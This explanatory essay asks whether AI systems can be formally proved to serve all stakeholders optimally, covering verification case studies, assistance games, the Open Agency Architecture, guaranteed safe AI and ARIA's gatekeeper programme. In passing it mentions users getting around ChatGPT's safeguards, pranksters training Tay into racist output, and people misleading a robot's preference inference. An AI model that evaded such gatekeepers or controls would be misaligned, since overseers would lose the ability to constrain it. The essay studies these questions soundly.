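# Can an AI system be formally proved to serve all stakeholders' interests optimally?

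## The claim to be proved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system does what someone has required of it. Engineers use it where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in operating-system kernels and the sorting routines that ship with programming languages. Some AI researchers want to require developers of powerful AI systems to prove, or come close to proving, that their systems behave acceptably.

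Most of what researchers hope to prove about AI systems concerns safety, meaning that a system avoids certain harms or keeps the probability of harm below a limit. The most ambitious claim of this kind would be that the system serves everyone it affects as well as possible. Here, stakeholders are the parties whose interests count, and an interest is whatever makes an outcome better or worse for one of them. Even with these definitions, the claim is too vague to prove or refute, because a proof needs every term to be defined precisely in advance.

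### Testing and proof

A tester can check a program that sorts lists of numbers by running it on sample lists. Thousands of correct results are good evidence that it works, but a list of just ten 32-bit whole numbers has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible contents, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers every list. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses sorting to distinguish proof from measurement, arguing that people can trust a sorting algorithm, whatever its track record, because they can show that it puts every admissible input in order. Agarwal's larger thesis is that nobody can certify an AI system's alignment this way over an open-ended range of inputs. Testing has already been a weak guide to the safety of AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users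 found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

A proof starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must achieve or avoid. For example, University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a chapter from a programming course, requires that a sorting program's output be in order and that each number occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

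The chapter then proves that a simple method called insertion sort meets both requirements. Insertion sort sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number just before the first element that is at least as large. The proof starts with the empty list, which is already in order. The next step is to assume that the program handles every list of some length correctly and to consider a list one number longer. The program sorts all but the first number, correctly by assumption, and then puts the first number where everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the result is in order. The insertion also adds one copy of that number and leaves the other counts unchanged. The program is therefore correct for the longer list too, and repeating the step proves it correct for lists of any length.

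Real programs are harder, and trying to prove them correct can turn up errors that years of use have missed. TimSort dates from 2002 and became the default sorting program in Python, Java and Android, so it runs on billions of devices. In 2013, de Gouw and de Boer's group at the Dutch research institute CWI tried to prove it correct and failed because it had a bug. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already sorted and keeps a record of their lengths. To keep this record short, it relies on each stretch being longer than the next two combined, but it enforced this rule only for the three most recent stretches. The group built an input with many short stretches that broke the rule further back and crashed the program. Their repaired version checks the four most recent stretches, and proving it correct took more than two million inference steps.

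That proof covered only the repaired program. According to *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018), Java's version still used the faulty rule to decide how much memory to set aside. That left room for 49 stretches, but the paper gives an input that needs 50.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For a sorting program, the world is little more than the computer it runs on, but even that can be modeled wrongly. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a bug in a binary search, a program that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved the program correct, tested it and put it in a well-known textbook. To find the midpoint of a range, it adds the two end positions and divides by two. This always works with mathematical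 integers, but many machines store integers only up to 2³¹ − 1. In a list of about a billion items, the sum can exceed that limit and turn negative. The bug went unnoticed for two decades, and Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had it too.

One remedy is to bring the machine's limits into the proof. Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues verified another of Java's sorting programs in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*. They proved that the output is in order and has the same contents as the input, that the program always halts without an error, and that it changes nothing else in memory. They proved separately that no integer overflows. Such a proof assumes less about the machine, but it still makes assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel that has been verified unusually thoroughly. They include that about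 340 lines of low-level code (for one family of processors) are correct, that the hardware works to specification, and that nobody has tampered with it. The seL4 project also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers.

The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. If it succeeds, it can produce a certificate, a mathematical object that makes the claim much easier to check than to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues, who combine a world model, a specification and a verifier in a framework they call guaranteed safe AI, note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so nobody has to understand it. People do have to trust that code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepting a bogus short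 proof of a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove, because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The software underneath a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified data-compression program. The verified code produced no memory errors, but the Lean runtime beneath it, which the proofs did not cover, had a buffer overflow.

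When an AI system acts among people, the guarantee depends far more on the world model, because the model has to describe those people. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *q* at each step, a guarantee proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand and the system takes a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent, even if the proof is flawless. They respond that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right that testing rests on such beliefs too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, that is some evidence about the next million, but the evidence is weaker if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around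 such cars.

### The claim written out

Stating the claim about stakeholders with the same precision requires two more terms. A policy is a rule for what the AI system does in every situation it may meet. In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use, it maps the system's past observations and actions to probabilities for its next action. A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is for one stakeholder. When outcomes depend on chance, a policy's score is the average over the outcomes it may lead to.

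Suppose an AI system affects three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, and could follow one of three policies with these utilities:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Each column contains a ranking. From best to worst, Ana's is A, B, C; Ben's is B, C, A; and Chen's is C, A, B. A ranking keeps the order of the scores but drops the distances between them, so Ana's would be the same if her scores were 10, 9 and 0. Measured utility keeps the distances too, and one standard way to give them meaning uses gambles. Chen's scores are 10 for C, 9 for A and 4 for B, which implies that Chen would be equally happy with A for certain and with a lottery that gives a five-in-six chance of C and a one-in-six chance of B. That test doesn't establish that one of Chen's points is worth the same as one of Ben's. Judging that Chen gains more than Ben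 loses is an interpersonal comparison, which requires a common scale for the two of them.

Now number the stakeholders from 1 to *n*, and write *u*ᵢ(π) for the utility that stakeholder *i* gets if the system follows policy π in the world that a model *m* describes. Let *F* be an aggregation rule, here a function that turns the stakeholders' utilities into one collective score. A system with policy π serves its stakeholders optimally if, for every world model *m* in a set *M* and every alternative policy π′ in a set Π,

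*F*(*u*₁(π), …, *u*ₙ(π)) ≥ *F*(*u*₁(π′), …, *u*ₙ(π′)) − ε.

The claim is that no alternative policy scores more than ε better than the one the system follows, whichever of the admitted models describes the real world. If the tolerance ε is zero, the system's policy must be optimal.

Optimality is a comparison between what the system does and everything else it might have done, including policies that nobody has thought of. That makes it a different kind of requirement from the specification of a sorting program, since we can check whether a list is in order by looking at that list alone. Likewise, a requirement that a robot never enters a certain room concerns only what that robot does.

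The formula also leaves six things for someone to fix before there is anything to prove:

1. The stakeholders. Somebody has to decide who is on the list from 1 to *n*, and the decision changes the results. Take Chen out of the example and policy C has nothing going for it, since B is better for both Ana and Ben.

2. Their utilities. The scores might track what people want, what they would want if they knew more, or how well their lives go. Someone also has to find the numbers out.

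3. The rule *F*. It settles how much one person's gain may cost another.

4. The alternatives Π. A policy can be the best of three and poor beside a fourth. A proof that covers only a short list of candidates is much easier to find, and worth correspondingly less.

5. The models *M*. With a single model, the proof fails to apply if that model is wrong. A larger set gives more protection but makes the claim harder to satisfy, because the same policy has to come out on top, within ε, in every one of them. If one model favours A by a wide margin and another favours B, there may be no policy for which the claim is true.

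6. The link between π and the machine that runs it. The formula is about a mathematical function. Ana, Ben and Chen have to deal with a physical computer running code, and someone must show, or assume, that the computer does what π prescribes.

### Three readings of "optimal"

In ordinary speech, "optimally serves everyone" could mean that the policy is best for each stakeholder at once. This is the strongest reading, and it needs no aggregation rule or comparison between people, because if one policy tops everyone's ranking, any sensible *F* will rank it first. The example has no such policy, since A is best for Ana, B for Ben and C for Chen. The claim can be true only when stakeholders' interests agree at least on which policy is best. When they don't, the claim is false and so cannot be proved.

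A weaker reading is that the policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. This reading also avoids comparisons between people. All three policies in the example are Pareto optimal, because moving away from A would make Ana worse off, moving away from B would make Ben worse off, and moving away from C would make Chen worse off. So a proof of Pareto optimality cannot be used to choose between them. The developer of a system that follows A could publish a correct proof that its policy is Pareto optimal, even though that policy gives Ben a utility of only 1.

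Pareto optimality rules out some policies. A policy worth (4, 4, 3) would fail the test, because B is better for all three people. The result also depends on which policies are in Π. If Π had included a policy worth (10, 5, 10), then A, B and C would all have failed. But the test rarely leaves only one policy. If the system can choose at random, even more options pass, because every lottery over A, B and C is also Pareto optimal. To see why, consider the sum of 19 times Ana's score, 40 times Ben's and 13 times Chen's. This sum is 347 for each policy, and therefore for any mixture of them. A mixture that was better for someone and worse for no one would have a sum above 347, so no such mixture exists.

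In the remaining reading, which the formula uses, "optimal" means best by an aggregation rule. Such a rule can single out a policy where Pareto optimality cannot, but different rules can select different policies. In the table, maximizing the sum of the utilities selects A, maximizing the lowest utility selects B, and maximizing the product selects C, while majority votes between pairs of policies form a cycle. Three developers could therefore each hold a valid proof that their system serves Ana, Ben and Chen optimally, even though each system follows a different policy.

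## Proposals for AI proved to serve many stakeholders

Several groups of researchers have proposed AI systems that would come with proofs about how they treat people. Some of these systems are meant to do as well as possible by a stated measure, and others only to keep harm within limits. Each proposal leaves some of the formula's six items for others to settle.

### Assistance games with one person

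The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his aim "provably beneficial AI". Its mathematical basis is the assistance game, in which a robot has to help a person without knowing at first what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and a world whose state changes as they act. At every step both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the human's goals. The human knows θ. The robot has only a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows this prior too. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

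Suppose the robot is about to make Ana a drink. Under the prior, there is a 60 percent chance that she wants coffee and a 40 percent chance that she wants tea. The drink she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. If Ana gives no sign, the robot's best choice is coffee, for an expected reward of 6. If she always takes out the tin for the drink she wants, the effort reduces the reward by 1, but the expected reward rises to 9. If she takes out the tea tin when she wants tea and otherwise does nothing, and the robot makes coffee unless it sees the tin, she always gets the right drink but makes the effort only 40 percent of the time. The expected reward is then 9.6. No pair of policies beats that, because the robot can tell the two cases apart only if Ana acts in at least one of them, and acting only when she wants tea, the less likely case, takes less effort on average.

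The robot can learn from Ana's inaction only because it knows what she would have done if she had wanted tea. Because they share a reward, Ana has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her, without anyone programming those aims separately. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the search for the best pair of policies in games of this kind to a standard problem in which one decision-maker acts on incomplete information.

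An optimal solution is also beneficial, in the sense that the best pair of policies can't leave Ana worse off on average than an idle robot would. This holds if the robot is free to do nothing, because idleness is then one of the options. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest benefit to the human as a natural requirement to verify within an assistance game.

All this depends on the world model, the prior, and the assumption that both players follow their policies. If Ana wants water and the prior gives water no probability, the robot will never bring it. If she wants tea but doesn't know about the tin, she will get coffee. The more recent *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has a single human and a prior that both players know, so either player can work out what the robot believes at any point.

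With one person, nobody has to list the stakeholders or choose an aggregation rule. The alternatives are all the pairs of policies the game allows, and the robot infers the utilities during the game. Somebody still has to supply the world model, including the prior, and a machine that carries out the robot's policy.

### Assistance games with several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to any number of principals, the people on whose behalf the robot acts. Each principal has a private reward function, and a function *W* combines these into one collective score. *W* corresponds to the aggregation rule *F*, and the designers have to choose it, for example by using the sum of the rewards or the lowest reward.

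Once *W* is specified, an optimality theorem holds. Suppose the robot watches everyone act and assigns a probability to each set of reward functions they might have. Then a policy that maximizes the expected value of *W* is best on average over those possibilities. This result comes close to the claim in the formula, but it depends on the robot's inferences about what people want, and people may now have a reason to mislead it.

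In the game with one human, Ana gained nothing by deceiving a robot that shared her reward. But in the earlier example with three people, Ben can gain by lying to a robot that maximizes the sum of their utilities. If everyone is honest, the robot chooses policy A, which has a total utility of 20 and gives Ben 1. If Ben claims that policy B is worth 12 to him instead of 5, the robot chooses B, because its reported total is now 21. Ben then gets 5 and the true total falls to 14, but a proof that the robot maximizes the sum of the reported utilities is still correct.

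The robot in these papers learns from demonstrations rather than numbers, but people can exaggerate those too. One common method looks for rewards under which the robot's behavior would match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ana and Ben are showing a robot how to divide its time between a garden and a workshop. Ana spends 40 percent of her demonstration in the workshop, and Ben, if he is honest, spends 60 percent, so the robot settles on 50. If Ben spends 80 percent there instead, the average rises to 60, which is what he wanted. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) generalize this in a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. With *N* demonstrators, each does best by aiming for *N* times their own ideal minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. They prove that a computer can find the best such demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation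 won't reliably keep people honest.

The incentive to mislead depends on who else is involved. In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues simulated two humans demonstrating routes through a grid of 30 squares with three features. The second human put weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the features. This person did best by taking the route they honestly preferred when the other human cared only about the first feature, but did better with a different route when the other human cared only about the third.

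The designers might look for a strategyproof method, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to mislead the robot. The same paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to such methods. If people care much more about what the robot will do than about their own demonstrations, a strategyproof method that uses no randomness must either let one person choose or limit the robot to two possible outcomes. The section "Combining rankings" covers the theorem.

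The follow-up paper proposes getting around this by learning from people while they do work that matters to them. Ben's 80 percent in the workshop then has a downside for him, because he is neglecting a garden he also cares about. Let β be the weight people put on the results of their own work, compared with a weight of 1 on the results of the robot's. Suppose a person makes a single choice among options worth whole numbers of points from 0 to *M*. Choosing anything but their favorite loses them at least one point, or at least β after weighting, and the most they can gain through the robot is *M*. If β is greater than *M*, they can never benefit from lying, whatever method the robot uses.

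Smaller weights also reduce the room for manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where the option with the most votes wins. If voting affects only the result, a third of the possible utilities leave room for manipulation. If each voter also receives the option they voted for, with the same weight as the result, the share falls to a ninth.

This remedy is poorly suited to a powerful AI system. The longer a robot works after learning from people, the less their own work counts by comparison, so β shrinks as the robot's decisions become more important. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the follow-up paper discusses, is an example of how people behave when they lose almost nothing by exaggerating. In 2016, pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours.

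The proposals also still have to compare different people's utilities. In one version of the game, the first paper assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total across all the options. That puts everyone on a common scale, but it also decides how much each person's gains count. The list of principals, the rule *W*, the world model and the machine are inputs too, and a policy that is optimal given those inputs can still be optimal for the wrong utilities.

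### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, had earlier drafted a plan that accounts for many stakeholders. He published it under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The plan is for an AI system powerful enough to help humanity through a period of acute danger without causing a catastrophe itself. The system has separate components for describing the world, recording what people want, searching for policies and checking them, rather than a single AI that does everything.

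Representatives of the stakeholders first use an agenda-setting system to agree on which principles and outcomes are up for negotiation. AI services called modelers then propose pieces of a formal world model, which humans review much as programmers review each other's code. The finished model would be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For example, it might put the chance that a dam fails somewhere between 0.5 and 3 percent, and a guarantee would have to hold across that whole range. In the formula, *M* is therefore a large set of models.

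Other AI services, called elicitors, help people express what they want in the model's formal language. Some look for scenarios that satisfy everything a person has written down but that the person would hate. If someone asks only for less traffic, an elicitor might show them a city that everyone has left, and the person can then add the missing requirement.

The next component searches for policies using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) inside the world model. Because stakeholders want different things, it trains policies for various weightings of their wishes.

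A verified simulator would then look for ways each policy could go wrong, using branch and bound. This technique divides the possibilities into groups, calculates a limit on how bad each group can be, and sets aside the groups that can't contain the worst case. AI systems may suggest where to look first. Bad suggestions would slow the search, but the limits would still be correct. According to Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), the result would be a certificate that bounds the probability of meeting each requirement. The section "Proving it of a real AI system" discusses whether anyone could build such a model or carry out such a check.

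The bargaining solver then calculates each policy's utility for each stakeholder and selects a Pareto optimal bargain, using a public source of random numbers if the bargain involves chance. Finally, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide by weighted majority vote whether to deploy the policy, or use another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

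So the plan's two kinds of result differ in strength. The certificate would show that a policy stays within the safety requirements in every admitted model. The bargaining solver would show only that the chosen policy is Pareto optimal among the candidates it received, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that those include the best ones. Suppose it produced two candidates for Ana, Ben and Chen, one worth (10, 1, 9) and one worth (4, 4, 3). Both are Pareto optimal within that list, because the first is worse for Ben and the second is worse for Ana and Chen. If the solver chose the second, all three people would be worse off than under policy B, worth (5, 5, 4), which the search had missed.

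Pareto optimality also does not determine which bargain to choose. Dalrymple would even let stakeholders bring different world models to the negotiation, which complicates the form of a Pareto optimal policy, as Andrew Critch's theorem in "Combining measured utilities" shows.

Kolly and Segerie object that the plan substitutes a political bargain for outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people really want. Someone has to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or generations, including people not yet born. Someone also has to decide who represents them, how much weight each has, and how to measure what each gains or loses. These are the formula's first three items, and the bargaining solver can't calculate anything until someone settles them.

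Dalrymple had already partly replied in the discussion below his draft. He wanted a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He wasn't aiming for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He compared his formal property to laws, which have reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around certain acts. This approach might work against violence and pandemics but probably not against cancer, because Dalrymple wants to define harm largely as crossing the boundary between a person and the outside world, and cancer develops inside that boundary.

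This answers the objection for the safety requirements, since people who disagree about most things can agree that a pandemic would be bad. But the objection still applies to the plan's bargaining solver, which chooses among policies that have passed the safety checks. Dalrymple seems to accept this. In comments that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, he says that using the architecture for governance would require a substantive decision about who gets the most bargaining power, and he mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates. In March 2024 he added a note to his draft calling it largely outdated and directing readers to the programme he was by then running for the British government.

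### Specifications that society would agree on

Other proposals drop the bargaining and require only that a system meet specifications people have written. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI from proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. Computers would check the proof and would not run code without one. This addresses the formula's sixth item, the link between a policy and a physical machine, more directly than the other proposals do. The hardware would also need a proof covering its design and resistance to tampering.

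AI systems could write the code and find the proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. An organization would impose its own requirements on its AI, such as never lying, escaping or inventing biological weapons. The AI would also have to meet higher-level safety standards "agreed upon by society", much as a new drug has to meet standards before it goes on sale. Rules about rules, which they call meta-contracts, might define a voting procedure for changing a requirement or, at the highest level, encode basic human values.

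They don't explain how a society would reach such an agreement or which values it would encode. They hope that networks of machine-enforced contracts could make all participants bear the costs they impose on others, and could eliminate the dilemmas in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. That would leave everyone involved better off, and it is the closest they come to a claim about serving all stakeholders. They don't prove it, and they list the design of suitable institutions as a problem for other researchers. The specifications they consider ready to write are much narrower, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

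The framework of guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, covers this proposal and several others. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The criteria could take the form of a risk curve, which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. For example, the curve might allow accidents that kill ten people to happen once in a thousand years, and accidents that kill a hundred to happen far less often. The word "ideally" makes the deliberation a recommendation, so a developer could write the criteria alone and still satisfy the rest of the definition.

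The framework also rules out specifications based on a score that can rise without limit. A system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no pressure to keep optimizing. That goal is close to the opposite of requiring that no alternative be better.

In the example with three people, suppose the specification is that nobody's utility may fall below 3. Policy A fails because Ben gets 1, while B and C pass. The policy worth (4, 4, 3) also passes, even though B is better for everyone. A proof of safety protects each person from the worst results, but it can be given for mediocre policies as well as good ones. It requires no comparison with alternatives, and no common scale unless the specification includes one.

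Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write limited safety properties by hand. At level 7, the specification contains everything humans might want in every context. A level 7 specification would come much closer to the goal of serving everyone, but the framework doesn't require one, and people would still need a way to resolve conflicts between different wants.

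The framework does let regulators and members of the public read a specification and challenge it, which they can't do if a developer trains and evaluates a system in secret. A certificate also lets parties who distrust each other confirm that a system meets the requirements they agreed on. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions. All of this is useful only once the parties agree on the requirements, because until then the verifier has nothing to check.

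### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, described "gatekeepers", systems that would use a formal world model and a specification to keep other AI systems within proved limits. The hope was that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

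Dalrymple brought the bargaining problem to the programme he directed at ARIA. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call for proposals dated 15 October, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. One of its five example problems was "quantitative bargaining solutions". ARIA assumed that stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances would sometimes be irreconcilable, and asked which methods of collective choice could best deal with that.

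Under this heading, ARIA gave two examples of technical work. One was to combine different people's requirements, of the form "reach these states and avoid those", into a single score for the system's behaviour over time. The other was to search the Pareto optimal policies, with a reasonable amount of computation, for one that carries out a chosen bargain. The £3.4 million, about 6 percent of the programme's budget, had to cover all five problems, including public deliberation and the governance of AI developers.

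Most of the money was for technical work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would develop safety guarantees for particular industries. One Oxford project concerns software that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's power grid. The households that own these devices have competing interests. The team has to write safety specifications and build tools for testing systems against those specifications, but it doesn't have to prove that the grid serves all the households as well as possible.

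The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA cancelled a competition to award £18 million to a single organization to develop the machine-learning parts of a gatekeeper, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA decided to broaden its tools for mathematical modeling and proof instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

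Nora Ammann, the programme's director by May 2026, explains in that month's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million has gone into those tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The bargaining problem remains an open research question. Ammann writes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risks and conflicting preferences, and she asks how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect. The thesis again mentions quantitative bargaining solutions, now with attention to cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a reasonable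 goal for safety rules, but it is much weaker than a proof that a system serves those publics optimally.

Current funding reflects the narrower focus. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks the software. The call on bargaining and governance is in the page's archive.

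### How the claims compare

None of these proposals includes a claim that a single policy would be best for every stakeholder at once. In assistance games, the goal is a policy that is optimal either for one person or under an aggregation rule that the designers supply. The Open Agency Architecture combines safety proofs with the choice of a policy that is Pareto optimal among those its search has found. The proofs in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in guaranteed safe AI and in ARIA's current programme would cover safety and other stated requirements, but not optimality for everyone.

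The table compares the proposals on the six items. "Not needed" means that the proposed kind of proof does not require that item, although a specification may still include it.

| Proposal | Stakeholders | Utilities | Aggregation rule | Alternatives | World models | Link to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game, one person | One person | Inferred, from a known prior | Not needed | All pairs of policies in the game | One, supplied by the designers | Left open |
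| Assistance game, several people | Left open | Inferred, and open to manipulation | Left open; the papers mostly use the sum | All the robot's policies in the model | One, supplied by the designers | Left open |
| Open Agency Architecture | Left open | Elicited with AI help | A Pareto optimal bargain; which one is left open | Policies that the search finds | A large set that humans review | Partly covered, by checks on the trained policy |
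| Tegmark and Omohundro | "Society", not defined further | Not needed | Not needed for the proof; left open for agreeing on standards | Not needed | Formal models of hardware, software and attackers | Covered, by hardware that checks proofs |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Left open; ideally those who deliberate together | Not needed | Not needed for the proof; left open for setting risk criteria | Not needed | One or more, erring on the side of caution | Part of what the guarantee should cover |
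| ARIA's programme in 2026 | Research question | Research question | Research question | Not needed for safety proofs | Tools for building them in development | Verified software and hardware in development |

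## Who counts as a stakeholder

Policy A is the best of the three in the example by total utility, with 20 points against 14 for B and 17 for C. But if the system also affects a fourth person, Dee, who gets 1 from A, 8 from B and 2 from C, the totals become 21, 22 and 19, and B is best.

Both results are easy to prove, and they don't contradict each other. A maximizes total utility for Ana, Ben and Chen, and B maximizes it for all three and Dee. If a developer leaves Dee off the list, the proof that A is optimal is still correct, and checking it won't reveal the omission.

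The developer could try to derive the list of stakeholders from a principle, such as that everyone the system affects should count, but the principle would then be an input to the proof, just as the list was. A good world model would show that Dee is affected and so belongs on the list. Somebody would still have to adopt the principle and decide whether "everyone" includes the fish and rivers that a dam affects.

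### Why designers have to choose

Some researchers hope to avoid such choices by having an AI system learn society's values and act on them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this fails because society has no single set of values to learn. Designers must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). These decisions affect how the system behaves, and designers can't "let the AI figure it out" because the decisions determine how it would do so.

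Democracies have the same difficulty. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen vote on whether to add Dee to the list. Adding her changes the policy from A to B, so Ana and Chen lose 5 points each and Ben gains 4. The proposal fails by two votes to one. If Dee can vote as well, the result is a tie. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) calls it circular to settle such questions by appealing to society's aggregate values.

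Baum uses "standing" to refer to whose ethical views count, but his argument also applies to whose interests count, which is what the claim about stakeholders concerns. As he notes, even if a system simply maximizes welfare, someone must still specify whether the total includes the welfare of future generations.

More data wouldn't remove the need to choose who counts as a stakeholder. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people do or believe can't show what an AI system ought to do, since people may be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whose behavior to include in the data, and whether to leave out sociopaths.

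The law sometimes provides a list of stakeholders. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for particular people. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain how designers could build AI systems that meet such duties. But the list varies with the legal setting. Directors of a Delaware company owe these duties mainly to its shareholders, but if the company also manages people's data in the European Union, it has to put its duties to those people first. Benthall and Shekman conclude that the choice "cannot be founded on purely technical considerations". Some lists are still better than others, and a law or a widely shared principle can be a sound reason for including Dee, but that reason comes from outside the proof.

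### Weights

A designer can also multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding up the results. Leaving someone out is the same as giving them a weight of zero. If Ana, Ben and Chen each have a weight of 1, B becomes the best policy once Dee's weight exceeds 6/7.

Weights matter even when nobody disputes who the stakeholders are. With only Ana, Ben and Chen, the earlier weights of 19, 40 and 13 produce a three-way tie between policies A, B and C. Slightly raising Ana's weight makes A win, raising Ben's makes B win, and raising Chen's makes C win. Each policy is therefore optimal for some set of positive weights.

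Weighting all stakeholders equally is one option among many. Baum contrasts elections, which generally count each voter once, with markets, which give wealthier people more influence. Benthall and Shekman write that in fiduciary law, a trustee's duty of impartiality allows unequal treatment of beneficiaries, as long as it isn't influenced by self-interest or favoritism.

### Difficult cases

About a quarter of humanity is under 15, Baum notes, and elections exclude children because they may lack the capacity to judge candidates. That is a reason to discount their opinions about how to heat a house, but not to ignore their interest in being warm. Baum thinks leaving children out may do little harm if their parents have standing, since parents care about their children's welfare.

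Lists of stakeholders often include nobody to represent foreigners. Suppose a self-driving car learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Driving faster benefits them, but the extra emissions harm people in other countries. Baum cites an estimate by Mersky and Samaras that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13 percent, which would be a large effect across all the world's cars. A proof that the car optimally serves its occupants, or even all the citizens of their country, would not show whether it serves people in other countries.

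People disagree about whether animals should count as stakeholders and how much weight they should get. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn only from humans, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse because they lack a farmhand's empathy. If the animals count too, the robots might treat them better, or even conclude that the animals should go free. Equal weights become implausible if the list of stakeholders extends to bacteria, which vastly outnumber people. Weighting by cognitive sophistication would solve that problem, but by the same reasoning a sufficiently sophisticated AI would count for more than a human.

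AI systems raise a further problem because people can copy them. Suppose an AI system gets 1 point from policy C and nothing from A or B. Adding it to the original three people leaves A ahead of C by 20 to 18, but adding four identical copies instead puts C ahead by 21 to 20. Including AI systems could therefore give them control of every decision. But Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them merely because they would outvote everyone else, and compares this to the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in South Africa.

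Future people could also outnumber everyone alive today, since the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. If they don't count, the best policy may use up resources they will need. If they count equally, their interests could outweigh those of people alive now on almost every question.

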